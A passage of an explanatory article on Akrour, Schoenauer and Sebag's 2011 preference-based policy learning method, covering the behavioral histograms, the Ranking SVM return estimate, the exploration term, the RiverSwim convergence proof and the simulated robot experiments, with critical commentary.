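# Preference-based Policy Learning (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011)

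## What problem did the paper set out to solve?

In preference-based policy learning, a robot learns a task from an expert who only says which of the robot's attempts is better. The expert doesn't write a scoring rule or show the robot what to do. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag presented the method in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* at ECML PKDD 2011, a European machine learning conference. The method is an early example of preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from comparisons of behavior instead of numerical rewards. In *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024) treats this field as the same as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name in work on large language models.

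Riad Akrour was a first-year doctoral student at the time, supervised by Michèle Sebag, of the French research council CNRS, and Marc Schoenauer, of the computer science institute Inria. Sebag and Schoenauer had founded TAO, a research team in Orsay, south of Paris, in 2003. LRI, the laboratory that housed the team, describes it as a merger of a machine learning group with researchers in evolutionary computation, which is optimization by random variation and selection. The 2011 method draws on both fields, as the robot learns from the expert's comparisons and then looks for better behavior by random variation.

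Symbrion, a European swarm robotics project that ran from February 2008 to January 2013, funded Akrour's doctorate. CORDIS, the European Union's research project database, describes very large swarms of robots that can dock with each other, share energy and computing power, and reprogram themselves without human supervision. They were intended for dangerous or uncertain places without people, such as space. Each robot was to be slightly larger than a sugar cube, according to the University of York (2008), one of the partners.

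### Policies, rewards and simulators

A small robot starts at one end of a maze and must reach the other. At every time step, it reads its infrared sensors and sets its two motors. A policy is the rule that turns the readings into motor commands, and in the 2011 paper it is a small neural network. One run of a policy for a fixed number of time steps is called a demonstration, or trajectory.

In standard reinforcement learning, a designer attaches a number, the reward, to each state the robot can be in. The policy return then says how good the policy is as a whole:

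$$J(\pi; s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi, s_0}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h r_h\right]$$

Here π is the policy, s₀ the starting state and r_h the reward at step h. 𝔼 is an average over runs, since chance affects what happens in each one. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that keeps the sum finite and makes early rewards count for more. Suppose the only reward is a 1 at the far end of the maze, and γ is 0.99. A run that gets there in 100 steps earns 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37. One that takes 200 steps earns about 0.13, and one that never gets there earns 0.

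If a robot scores points only for completing the task, an untrained robot almost always scores 0, and the score doesn't show which of its failures came closest. Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2015), in *Learning with the human in the loop*, compare this kind of reward to a needle in a haystack. The designer can instead give points for progress, such as getting nearer to the exit, but Sebag et al. note that this takes significant expertise in both the task and reinforcement learning.

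The standard theory also assumes the Markov property, which means that the description of the current state includes everything about the past that matters for the next decision. The robot in the 2011 experiments had infrared sensors with a range of 6 cm, so its readings were the same everywhere away from the walls. A designer can add memory to the state description to tell these places apart, but that makes the set of states larger. The size of the set that reinforcement learning can handle is already limited, because errors in estimating returns build up over time.

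Finally, reinforcement learning takes a great many trials. A physical robot hits things and wears out during them, and Sebag (2013), in *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, lists these "hazards and fatigue" among the drawbacks of exploration. Researchers therefore tend to train in a simulator, a program that computes what happens after a given action in a given situation. How well the policy then works on the real robot depends on how accurate the simulator is.

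### Why swarms are hard

Akrour and colleagues saw problems with simulating robot swarms and asked whether a robot could learn a policy without a simulator, while keeping human labor and computation within reasonable limits.

- The cost grows faster than the number of robots. The paper states this without a derivation, but it is easy to believe if robots sense and obstruct each other: 10 robots form 45 pairs, and 100 robots form 4,950.
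- Robots off the same production line differ, because manufacturing is never exact. Physical experiments therefore vary a lot from one to the next, which severely limits how accurate a simulation can be.

The third obstacle is that nobody knows what the individual robot should do, and a better simulator would not change that. A swarm's designer has a goal for the group and must work back from it to a rule for each robot. This is an inverse problem, and the paper's example is designing the behavior of an ant so that the colony gets a given job done. Without knowing the right individual behavior, a designer can't write a reward for it or demonstrate it. Even a designer who knew it would have trouble demonstrating it through a robot's sensors and motors.

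Comparisons avoid this problem because the expert can watch two runs of the whole group and say which went better, without needing an opinion on what any one robot should have done.

This argument is stronger against individual rewards than against rewards in general. Someone who can judge a group can often score it too, and a group score could serve as a reward. In the 2011 paper's two-robot test, a program standing in for the expert compares hidden scores for the ground the pair has covered. The remaining objection is the practical one that computing such a score requires knowing where all the robots are, which is easy in a simulator but hard with 6 cm sensors.

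### What each approach needs from a person

Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, put the alternatives in order of the expertise they require, and Sebag's 2015 talk repeats the ordering. Applied to the maze, from most to least demanding, the person must:

1. give a reward for every state the robot can be in (reinforcement learning);
2. steer a good or nearly good run through the maze (inverse reinforcement learning);
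3. take the robot's own run and improve it (co-active learning);
4. say which of two runs is better (preference-based learning).

The simplest way to use a demonstrated run is behavioral cloning, which treats each moment of the run as a training example pairing a state with the expert's action. Sebag warns that a single error might be fatal. The examples all come from states the expert visited, so one wrong action puts the robot in a state where it has no example to follow, and further errors become likely. The 2011 paper attributes this weakness mainly to the lack of planning.

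Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward that would explain the expert's run, and then trains on that reward. The designer first supplies features φ(s) of each state, such as a car's speed or whether it is hitting a pedestrian. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, r(s) = ⟨w, φ(s)⟩, with unknown weights w. The return of a whole trajectory u is then also a weighted sum:

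$$J(u) = \Big\langle w, \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h \phi(s_h) \Big\rangle$$

The algorithm alternates between finding the best policy for the current weights and changing the weights so that the expert's run scores higher than every policy found so far. The expert's actions must score higher than the alternatives by some margin, because a reward that is the same everywhere would make every policy optimal and so fit any run.

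In *APRIL* (2012), the follow-up to the 2011 paper, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag list three differences between inverse reinforcement learning and their approach. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an optimal trajectory, whereas their approach receives small pieces of information one at a time (whether or not a run is better than the best so far). Inverse reinforcement learning also solves a full reinforcement learning problem in every round, using a model of the world, and relies on features chosen by someone who knows the task. In the 2011 paper, they regard the starting trajectory as the main limitation, since an expert's run is rarely optimal, least of all when expert and robot have different bodies. Maximizing the worst-case return over all possible weights would remove the expert's influence, but they object that this gives very conservative policies.

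Co-active learning was not yet an option for robots in 2011; the version that *Programming by Feedback* discusses dates from 2013. In that version, a person nudges the robot's trajectory toward something better, and the robot generalizes from the corrections. Because the person does the exploring, this helps the robot avoid getting stuck on a mediocre solution. But the person must know which change would be an improvement, and nobody knows that for a single robot in a swarm.

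With comparisons, the expert only has to recognize progress. The robot produces every demonstration itself, so it never has to imitate something its body can't do. The expert can also notice when the robot is stuck in a poor behavior, which is harder for methods that improve the return step by step from wherever they start. Akrour added in 2024 that expert demonstrations suit tasks people already know how to solve and leave little room for the robot to find a new solution.

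However, "least demanding" refers only to the knowledge required. According to the 2014 paper, the approach still assumes dedicated experts who take the time to watch the demonstrations and rank them reliably.

### What the robot has to do without

Akrour and colleagues (2011) find in their survey of earlier work that the search for a good policy normally relies on expert support, a simulator or other predictive model, and a compact description of the states or policies. They reduce the expert's support to comparisons, do without a predictive model, and have to build the compact description from very little.

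A comparison of two runs provides much less information than a reward function can. A reward function can give the robot a number at every time step, and a maze run in the 2011 experiments lasted up to 2,000 steps. A comparison gives a single judgment about whole runs and doesn't show which part of a run was good. Human patience is also limited, so the authors limited themselves to a few dozen to a couple of hundred judgments.

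That may not be a bad trade compared with one good demonstration. In the 2013 talk, Sebag reported a comparison on two standard test problems, a car that must get up a hill and a simulated cancer treatment. Inverse reinforcement learning received the best trajectory out of 1,000. The 2012 follow-up algorithm needed about 15 better-or-worse judgments, each one bit of feedback, to match its performance.

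The method also does without informed features, such as the robot's distance to the exit, to an obstacle or to another robot. A simulator can compute these distances because it tracks every position, but a real robot with short-range sensors has only its own log of sensor readings and motor commands. This limitation matters a great deal because the robot must learn from a small number of comparisons. If it could describe each run by its final distance to the exit, a handful of comparisons would be enough to learn that smaller is better. With only raw logs, it must first find a description in which good and bad runs look different.

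The remaining problem is direct policy learning, which means searching the policy's possible settings θ for the one with the highest return J(θ). If there is a formula for J, the search can follow its slope. If there is no formula but a computer can calculate J, as when a program learns to play Tetris, trial-and-error optimization works. In the swarm setting, J is unknown and the robot has to learn it from evidence. The 2011 method does this in a loop. The robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the robot updates its estimate of the return and uses it to find the next policy to show. The authors tested this loop in a simulator for reproducibility, but did not give the learning algorithm access to the simulator's internal information.

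### Ranking actions instead of policies

*Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011), presented at the same conference, also replaced rewards with preferences, but out of a different concern, that numerical rewards are often arbitrary. The 2012 journal version, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues), gives the example of an earlier medical study that assigned a reward of −60 to a patient's death. People can judge actions without such numbers, as chess annotators do when they mark moves as good, dubious or a blunder. These marks rank the moves without measuring how much better one is than another.

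Cheng and colleagues rank actions within a state. In the maze, their algorithm would put the robot at a junction, turn it left, and follow the current policy to the end of the run. It would then do the same for a right turn. If turning left gives the better result, the algorithm records that left beats right at that junction. From many such records it learns to rank the actions in any state, including states it has not tried. The new policy takes the top-ranked action in every state, and the process repeats. In Akrour and colleagues' method, the expert sees whole runs rather than choices at a junction, and the robot learns to rank whole policies.

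Ranking actions gives much more detailed information, but it requires returning the robot to the same state repeatedly, which in practice takes a simulator. Fürnkranz and colleagues themselves call this a strong prerequisite, and it rules out the method for the swarms Akrour and colleagues had in mind. The preferences in Fürnkranz and colleagues' case studies were also computed from outcomes, without a person watching.

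The German group's framework is more general in that it allows two trajectories to be incomparable, as when one cancer treatment shrinks the tumor more and another is less toxic. Akrour and colleagues fit a single score to each policy, so their robot always rates one of two policies higher or both as equal, even where a doctor might decline to choose.

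## How does the robot learn from comparisons?

Akrour and colleagues designed a four-step loop in which the robot keeps an archive of every policy it has demonstrated, along with the expert's ranking of them. The robot uses this ranking to fit a policy return estimate, a formula that scores any run. In the last step, self-training, the robot tries out new policies without the expert, scores them with the estimate, and picks the next one to demonstrate.

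The estimate has to work on runs the expert has never seen, so the robot must describe each run using only its own log.

### Turning a run into a histogram

The robot in the 2011 experiments had eight infrared sensors and two motors, so it logged ten numbers per time step, or 20,000 over a run of 2,000 steps. It compressed these by grouping similar readings into sensorimotor states.

The first reading becomes the first state. The robot then compares each later reading with every state on its list. The distance between them is the largest difference in any one of the ten numbers. If every state is further away than a threshold ε, the reading becomes a new state. The states have no preassigned meanings, but one might correspond to driving forward with nothing in range, and another to turning with a wall on the left.

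The behavioral representation μ of a policy is a histogram of the time it spends in each state:

$$\mu[i] = \frac{|\{h : \|x_h - s_i\|_\infty < \varepsilon\}|}{H}$$

Here x_h is the reading at step h, s_i is the i-th state, and H is the number of steps in the run.

The list of states grows as new policies take the robot into new situations. Old histograms stay usable because the robot can add a 0 for each state discovered later, so (0.8, 0.2) becomes (0.8, 0.2, 0). Adding 0 is a slight simplification. An old reading can be within ε of both an old state and a newer one, so a strict recount might not give 0. This overlap also means that the fractions in this formula can add up to more than 1. In their 2012 follow-up, Akrour and colleagues describe fractions that add up to exactly 1, which would require assigning each reading to a single state.

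The expert has to choose ε. *Open-Ended Evolutionary Robotics* (Delarboulas, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2010), the earlier Symbrion paper by the same team that the clustering comes from, describes two ways to get it wrong. If ε is too small, every reading becomes its own state and no two runs look alike, and if it is too large, all readings fall into one state and every run looks the same. Halving ε can double the number of states for each independent way in which the readings vary, so there can be up to 8 times as many states with three such ways and up to 1,024 times as many with ten. Delarboulas and colleagues aimed for a few hundred states, and the 2011 experiments stayed below 1,000.

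The histogram doesn't record the order of events, so a run that follows a wall and then crosses open floor can look the same as one that does the reverse. It also depends on where the robot starts, although discarding the first part of each run reduces this effect.

### Why the robot doesn't compare network weights

The expert's preferences are about what the robot does. The robot's neural network has only a little over a hundred weights, which describe each policy compactly but are a poor guide to how the robot will behave.

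One problem is that nearly identical weights can produce very different behavior. Akrour and colleagues give the example of a robot turning left or right at an obstacle. A tiny change in the weights can reverse the turn, and the robot may then spend the rest of the run in a different part of the arena.

Very different weights can also produce identical behavior. The networks in the 2011 experiments had ten hidden neurons. Swapping two of them along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the motor commands, and there are 3,628,800 ways to order ten neurons. A score computed as a weighted sum of the network weights would generally differ between these orderings, even though the expert would see no difference.

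Recent work on larger networks starts from the same problem. Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *From Parameters to Behaviors*, compressed policy networks by up to five orders of magnitude while keeping most of the behaviors they could produce. They measured how alike two policies were by comparing the actions each chose in a sample of states. A follow-up by Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues (2026), *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression*, argues that this comparison misses how small differences in action build up over a run, so that two policies that nearly always act alike can end up in very different places. The follow-up instead compares how often policies visit each state, which is close to what the 2011 histogram measures.

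The robot still needs the weights to run a policy, so it searches among weights but learns preferences among histograms. It has to run a policy to find out which histogram a set of weights produces. This separation makes the policy return estimate independent of the network's design, so the robot can keep the estimate if it switches to a different kind of network.

### The first two demonstrations

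Before the loop can start, the expert needs two runs to compare, but random weights usually produce uninteresting behavior that is hard to rank. Tenedini and colleagues likewise note that random sampling favors similar policies that often don't explore.

Akrour and colleagues therefore choose the first policy for its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its time over many states:

$$-\sum_i \mu[i] \log \mu[i]$$

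A run that stays in one state has an entropy of 0, while one that spends equal time in each of 100 states has an entropy of log 100, about 4.6.

Delarboulas and colleagues had already used this entropy as a "curiosity instinct", with robots evolving policies to maximize it. They warned that it could reward pointless activity, such as dancing in front of a wall. That matters less here, because the first run only gives the expert something to compare later runs with. A more serious limitation is that the robot needs something to sense. In an empty area, every policy visits the same single state, so the entropy is always 0.

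The second policy is the one that differs most from the first. Let a be the number of states that only the new run visits, b the number that only the first run visits, and c the number that both visit. The diversity of the two runs is

$$\Delta = \frac{a + b - c}{\sqrt{(a+c)(b+c)}}$$

Two runs that visit exactly the same states have a diversity of −1, and two with no states in common have a diversity of at least 2. The authors want the second run to visit as many states as possible that the first did not, so that the expert can rank the two easily and the robot learns something from the answer.

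The formula doesn't quite achieve this, because it can favor a run that does very little. Suppose the first run visited 100 states. A run through 100 entirely new states has a diversity of 200/100 = 2, while a run that stays in one of the original states scores 98/10 = 9.8. If the random policies include an idle one, the robot may well pick it. The expert would probably find this pair easy to rank, but the robot would learn less about different kinds of activity.

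Fraschini and colleagues use a similar combination to select policies for their training set, adding a policy's entropy to its divergence from the population average. The sum equals the average rarity of the states the policy visits, so a policy that stays idle in a common state gets a low score.

### Fitting the policy return estimate

Once the loop is running, the expert places each new run in the ranking of the archive. For a tenth run, this takes at most four comparisons if the expert starts in the middle of the ranking and halves the remaining range each time. The authors count each placement as one call to the expert. Placing the tenth run gives the robot nine new ordered pairs, for a total of 45. In its summary of the method, *Direct Value Learning* (Meunier, Deguchi and colleagues, 2012) describes a simpler version in which the expert compares each run only with the best so far, which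 yields one pair per run.

The policy return estimate is a weighted sum of the histogram's entries, with one weight for each sensorimotor state:

$$J(\mu) = w \cdot \mu$$

To find the weights w, number the archived policies from worst to best and solve

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimize} \quad & \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C \sum_{i>j} \xi_{ij} \\
\text{subject to} \quad & w \cdot \mu_i - w \cdot \mu_j \ge 1 - \xi_{ij} \quad \text{and} \quad \xi_{ij} \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } i > j
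\end{aligned}$$

For each pair, the better run should score at least 1 more than the worse run, a gap called the margin. If a pair falls short, its slack ξ measures by how much, and the constant C sets the penalty for the shortfall. The term ½‖w‖² keeps the weights small. It is needed because, with only a few dozen demonstrations and hundreds of weights, many different sets of weights would fit the same ranking.

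This is the Ranking SVM, which Joachims introduced in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002) to learn from users' clicks. If someone skips the second search result and clicks the third, the third should probably rank higher for that search. Finding the weights that satisfy as many of these orderings as possible is intractable in general. Joachims made the problem manageable by penalizing the slacks instead. The new problem has no local optima, so an algorithm can't get stuck on a mediocre solution.

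Here is a small example with C = 1. Suppose the robot knows three states: open floor, wall ahead and wall alongside. The expert has seen two policies and prefers B:

- Policy A has the histogram (0.8, 0.2, 0). It mostly wanders across open floor.
- Policy B has the histogram (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). It spends a good deal of time following walls.

The difference between them is d = B − A = (−0.5, 0.1, 0.4), and its squared length is 0.25 + 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.42. The best w must point in the direction of d, because any other component would make w longer without increasing the gap between the scores. So w = kd for some number k. The gap is then 0.42k, and as long as this is no more than 1, the quantity to minimize is

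$$0.21k^2 + (1 - 0.42k)$$

The minimum is at k = 1, which gives w = (−0.5, 0.1, 0.4). The scores are J(A) = −0.4 + 0.02 = −0.38 and J(B) = −0.15 + 0.03 + 0.16 = 0.04.

The gap of 0.42 falls short of the margin, so the slack is 0.58 and the total objective, which the robot minimizes, is 0.79. Meeting the margin would require k ≈ 2.38 and raise the objective to about 1.19. With C = 1, it is therefore better for the robot to accept the shortfall and keep the weights small.

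From this single comparison, the robot has learned to score a policy lower for being on open floor and higher for following walls. A candidate X with histogram (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) follows walls even more than B does, and it scores −0.05 + 0.02 + 0.28 = 0.25.

### How the weights differ from a value function

The weight of a state is different from its value in the usual reinforcement learning sense. The optimal value function V*(s) is the most reward the robot can expect to collect from state s onward. Sebag explains value with a treasure hunt, in which the value of a place depends on its distance from the treasure along the known routes. As the robot discovers better policies, its estimate of V*(s) can only go up.

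A weight in the 2011 method depends on which policies the expert has seen so far, so it can go up or down. Suppose the best early runs reach a doorway and stop there. Time at the doorway then distinguishes good runs from bad ones, so its weight is high. Once later runs go straight through to the exit, the runs that linger at the doorway are the worse ones, and the weight falls. The optimal value of the doorway hasn't changed, since the robot still has to pass through it.

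With a value function, the robot can choose the action that leads to the most valuable state, but it needs a model of the world to predict where each action leads. The 2011 weights score only whole runs, so they require no such model, but the robot can't use them directly to choose its next action.

Meunier and colleagues learned a value function from comparisons. They placed one robot behind another and let both drive straight ahead. Small mechanical differences made the follower lose the leader after about 53 time steps on average, so the team assumed that each moment in a run was better than the ones after it. They fitted a score to these comparisons with the same kind of ranking problem, but scored individual camera images. To choose an action, the robot also needed to know what it would see after turning, which the team approximated by shifting the camera image sideways. This is a neat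 solution for a camera, but it's hard to see an equivalent for eight short-range infrared sensors.

### Choosing the next policy

The robot improves its network with a (1+λ) evolution strategy, where 1 stands for the current best policy and λ for the number of variants in each round. It can't follow the slope of the estimate because it has no formula connecting the network's weights to the histogram.

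The robot makes the variants by adding random noise to the network weights of the current policy. It runs each variant, builds its histogram and computes a selection score. The robot uses the best variant to decide where to search in the next round. The amount of noise grows after an improvement and shrinks otherwise. After a set number of rounds, the robot shows the expert the policy with the highest score.

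With the paper's maze settings of seven variants and ten rounds, the robot makes 70 runs for every one the expert watches. This saves the expert a lot of time, but a physical robot would still have to make all those runs, which would cause wear.

The policy return estimate alone would be a poor selection score because it gives a weight of 0 to any state that no archived run has visited. Suppose a candidate Y spends its whole run in a narrow passage that the robot has never sensed before. Its score is J(Y) = 0. That is better than A but slightly worse than B, and well below the 0.25 of candidate X. The robot would keep choosing more of what the expert already liked. Akrour and colleagues therefore add an exploration term E:

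$$F(\mu) = J(\mu) + \alpha E(\mu), \qquad E(\mu) = \min_{\mu' \in \text{archive}} \Delta(\mu, \mu')$$

E is the candidate's diversity relative to the most similar run in the archive, computed with the same formula as for the second demonstration. Using the most similar run limits the formula's bias toward idle runs, because once the expert has seen a run that sits in a particular state, another run that sits there gets the lowest possible value, −1.

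Candidate X visits the same three states as B, so E(X) = −1. Candidate Y shares no states with either archived run. Its diversity is 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 relative to A and 4/√3 ≈ 2.31 relative to B, so E(Y) ≈ 2.12.

| Candidate | J | E | F with α = 0.05 | F with α = 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X (more wall following) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Y (unknown state) | 0 | 2.12 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

Y overtakes X once α exceeds 0.25/3.12, or about 0.08. This threshold also depends on C. If C were large enough to enforce the full margin, all the values of J would be about 2.38 times as large, and α would have to exceed about 0.19.

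The robot adjusts α after each demonstration:

$$\alpha_t = \begin{cases} g\,\alpha_{t-1} & \text{if the new policy is a success} \\ g^{-1/p}\,\alpha_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The factor g is greater than 1, and p is the number of failures that cancel out one success. With g = 1.5 and p = 4, a success raises α from 0.10 to 0.15 and four failures bring it back to 0.10, so α stays level in the long run if one demonstration in five succeeds. The paper defines success inconsistently. In the text, the new policy must beat every policy in the archive, while the formula compares it only with the previous one.

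Preference-based Policy Learning borrows this rule from evolution strategies, which take larger steps after a success and smaller ones after a failure. It is less clear that the rule suits exploration. A robot stuck in a poor behavior will have a series of failures, and each one reduces the reward for trying something new. With the settings above, eight failures in a row cut α by more than half. New rankings also change the estimate, which may be enough to get the robot out of that behavior, but the rule doesn't guarantee it. In 2012 Akrour and colleagues described the selection score as heuristic and replaced it with one that takes into account how much the expert's next answer could help.

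## What did the proof and the experiments show?

Akrour and colleagues proved that the method converges for a simple artificial problem. They then ran three experiments in simulation, with a program in place of the expert.

### Convergence on a line of states

The artificial problem, RiverSwim, has N states in a line. The robot starts at the left end, moves left or right at each step, and should get to the right end. A policy fixes one move for every state, so there are 2ᴺ policies. But the robot never gets past the first state in which its policy goes left, so the number of that state (the policy's reach) is enough to describe the robot's behavior. The expert always prefers the policy with the greater reach.

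The proof uses a simplified histogram that records only whether the robot visited each state (1) or not (0). Suppose the archive holds one policy with a reach of 2 and another with a reach of 5. They differ in states 3, 4 and 5. The smallest weight vector that gives the required margin of 1 assigns 1/3 to each of these states and 0 to every other state.

A policy with a reach of 5 then scores 1, but so does a policy with a reach of 6, because the robot has no evidence about state 6. Only the exploration term favors going further. For policies with reaches i and j, the diversity formula becomes

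$$\Delta = \frac{|i-j| - \min(i,j)}{\sqrt{ij}}$$

A reach of 5 is already in the archive, so its exploration value is −1. A reach of 6 gets (1 − 5)/√30 ≈ −0.73, so it beats a reach of 5 for any positive α.

| Reach | J | E | F with α = 0.1 | F with α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0.60 | −0.67 |
| 5 (in archive) | 1 | −1 | 0.90 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | −0.73 | 0.93 | −0.46 |
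| 7 | 1 | −0.51 | 0.95 | −0.01 |

The robot also has to generate the better policy. In the proof, it makes each new policy by copying the current best and flipping each move with probability 1/N. To get past state 5, it must flip the move in state 5 and keep the moves in states 1 to 4, which has probability (1/N)(1 − 1/N)⁴, or 6.6% on a line of 10 states. However far the robot has got, the probability of getting further is at least 1/(eN), or 3.7% for 10 states.

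This bound means that an improvement takes at most eN draws on average, and the robot needs at most N − 1 improvements. On a line of 20 states, the robot therefore needs at most about 1,030 draws on average, whereas picking policies at random would take about 524,000 to find one that reaches the end.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the expert never makes a mistake and that every move succeeds. RiverSwim is also an easy case because any policy short of the best can be improved by changing its action in one state, so the robot can't get stuck with a poor policy.

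A less obvious assumption is that α is small enough. With α = 2, as the table shows, a policy that never leaves the first state beats one that reaches state 6, because of the formula's bias toward idle runs. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag argue that any policy with a shorter reach than the best loses at least 1/N on the estimate, so a small enough α keeps it from winning.

But α doesn't stay fixed. With g = 1.5, each success multiplies α by 1.5 but adds only 1 to the best policy's score, so a long enough series of successes makes α too large. The proof doesn't cover this case, but it would probably only delay the robot, because the idle policy would fail, α would fall, and the idle policy would get an exploration value of −1 from then on.

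The simplified histogram matters even more. A robot whose policy turns back at state 5 ends up going back and forth between states 4 and 5, and one that turns back at state 6 does the same between 5 and 6. If the histogram records the fraction of time spent in each state, and we ignore the first few steps, comparing reaches of 2 and 5 gives weights of −0.5 to states 1 and 2 and 0.5 to states 4 and 5. A reach of 5 then scores 0.5 and a reach of 6 only 0.25, because the robot spends half its time in a state that has no weight yet. The better policy would win only if α exceeded about 0.93, so a small α would now keep the robot from going further. The robots in the experiments used time fractions, so the proof doesn't carry over to them.

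### The test setup

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag ran the experiments in Roborobo, a publicly available robot simulator, so that others could reproduce them. The robots moved in an arena of 6.4 square meters, their neural networks had 121 weights, and the clustering threshold ε was 0.45. All results are averages over 41 independent runs of the whole learning process.

The authors compared five algorithms:

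| Algorithm | How it differs from the full method |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | |
| Parametric version | Fits the estimate to network weights instead of histograms |
| Random initialization | Starts from random policies instead of selecting them for entropy and diversity |
| Expert only | Has no estimate, so the expert judges every candidate |
| Novelty search | Ignores preferences and shows the policy least like its nearest neighbors in the archive |

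The comparison with "expert only" is the most important. Both algorithms look for better policies by random variation, so the difference between them shows how many demonstrations the learned estimate saves.

### The grid

The first experiment is a two-dimensional version of RiverSwim. The robot starts in the lower left corner of a 4×4 grid and has 16 steps to get to the upper right corner and stay there. There are 4¹⁶ policies, or about 4.3 billion, but they produce only 6,334 different histograms. That is few enough to score them all, so Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag skipped the random variation and always showed the policy with the highest selection score.

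Novelty search found an optimal policy first, at about the 20th demonstration, while the full method took about 30. In a space this small, trying something different every time is enough. The full method then made better use of what it had found, producing about 25 optimal policies in the first 100 demonstrations, compared with two for novelty search. This is some evidence that the estimate reflected what the expert wanted, but a user who needed only one good policy would still have done better with novelty search.

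Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag also ran the method without its exploration term and concluded that the term is important. They report this test only for the grid, the problem where exploration alone works best, so it is unclear how much the term contributes in the larger problems.

### The maze

In the second experiment, a robot had 2,000 time steps to cross a maze. A robot that knew the way would need about 1,000. The emulated expert preferred the run that reached the goal area earlier or, if neither reached it, the run that came closer. It called a tie if the difference was less than 50 time steps or 50 units of distance.

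The full method first reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 for the expert-only variant. The authors call this a speed-up of about 3, though the ratio is closer to 3.6. They attribute it to the estimate, which filters out unpromising policies before the expert sees them. They don't state in the text how much the 41 runs varied. The plots stop at around 100 demonstrations, so the figure of 140 appears only in the text.

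The parametric version was no faster than expert only. "Preference-based Policy Learning" also compared the two representations without the exploration term, to test the accuracy of the estimate by itself, and learning from the network weights was again very limited. This is the clearest result in the paper, because the two versions differ only in how they describe a policy.

 The special initialization, on the other hand, made no difference after the first few demonstrations.

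Novelty search did worse than expert only. Akrour and colleagues suggest that it might not scale to large policy spaces. Another possible reason is that their version measures novelty with the same diversity formula as the exploration term, so it looks for new sensor readings rather than new places. The robot's sensors have a short range, so it can cross much of the maze without getting new readings.

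### What the 39 demonstrations cost

The robot made far more runs than the expert saw. In the maze, 39 demonstrations at 70 trial runs each come to roughly 2,700 runs of 2,000 steps. With expert only, the robot made just the 140 runs that the expert watched. The paper doesn't report these totals, which are calculated from its settings.

The paper gives no speed for a physical robot, but at ten steps per second, the expert would watch for about 2 hours instead of 8, while the robot would run for about 150 hours instead of 8. Someone would also have to return the robot to the start for each run. *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, describes a later test on a physical robot in which the expert did this by hand.

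This is a serious problem for a method meant to work without a simulator. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, note that algorithms of this kind need so many runs that researchers often assume a simulator is available. The 2011 experiments show that the robot can learn without access to the simulator's internal information, but not that it can learn in a reasonable time outside a simulator.

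It is also unclear how much the expert has to do in each call. Leaving ties aside, a full ranking of 39 policies fixes the order of 741 pairs. An expert who places each new run by repeatedly halving the ranking needs up to 171 comparisons in total. With Expert only, the expert just has to judge whether each new run beats the best so far, which would take 139 comparisons for 140 demonstrations. Counted in comparisons, the speed-up could disappear, although the expert would still have far fewer new runs to watch.

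In their 2012 follow-up, Akrour and colleagues describe the earlier method differently, saying that the expert compares each demonstration only with the previous best. That would mean 38 comparisons against 139, so the speed-up would still hold. But this description doesn't fit the 2011 learning problem, which uses every pair. Wirth and colleagues write that a ranking contains more information than a single preference, but it isn't clear whether experts can provide one reliably.

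### Two robots

The third experiment is closest to the swarm problem. Two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena together. The emulated expert counted the tiles that either robot explored while the two were less than 100 units apart, and preferred the higher count. The task is difficult because under most policies the robots wander and are rarely near each other. Their sensors also barely distinguish another robot from an obstacle.

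The full method needed about a tenth as many demonstrations as expert only, its best result in the paper. The robots made 35 trial runs per demonstration instead of 70, so the full method needed only about 3.5 times as many runs in total as expert only, compared with nearly 20 times as many in the maze.

Novelty search did slightly but significantly worse than expert only. The special initialization again made little difference after the first steps, and the authors thought it might even be harmful in the end. They report results for the parametric version only in the maze, but Sebag said in the 2013 talk that it was also inefficient with two robots.

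The robots started in random positions, but "Preference-based Policy Learning" doesn't specify how often these changed. If they changed between demonstrations, a pair that happened to start close together would have had an advantage, and the expert's preference would partly reflect luck. Wirth and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no algorithm that could deal with preferences between runs from different starting states. If the positions did change every time, the tenfold speed-up suggests that the method can tolerate some of this noise.

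The experiment used only two robots, far fewer than a swarm. It supports the argument for comparing group behavior, but it doesn't test whether the number of demonstrations stays manageable with 10 or 100 robots.

### The emulated expert

All three experiments used an emulated expert instead of a person. It compared runs using the robots' exact positions and the same criterion every time, without fatigue. A person watching a 2,000-step run would have to remember how close the robot came to the goal and compare that with runs seen much earlier. The ties in the maze account for some of this difficulty, but they don't represent mistaken rankings. A person might also rank two failed runs by something other than distance, such as whether the robot seemed to be exploring or just spinning in place.

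The speed-ups therefore show how well the method learns from consistent answers to a clearly defined question. They are good evidence that the histograms contain enough information to predict such answers from a few dozen demonstrations. Whether people would give answers of this quality was still largely an open question when Akrour returned to it in 2024. He said the field's reliance on simulated users was understandable because it helps make experiments reproducible, but that little was known about how well simulated users match real ones.

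## What did the paper leave open, and what has happened since?

Akrour and colleagues named three problems at the end of the 2011 paper: the number of sensorimotor states, the length of self-training, and the possibility that the expert likes or dislikes only part of a run. The experiments also left open what happens when the expert makes mistakes and whether the method works on physical robots. The team worked on several of these problems until 2014, and deep learning later changed how researchers approach them.

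### Too many states

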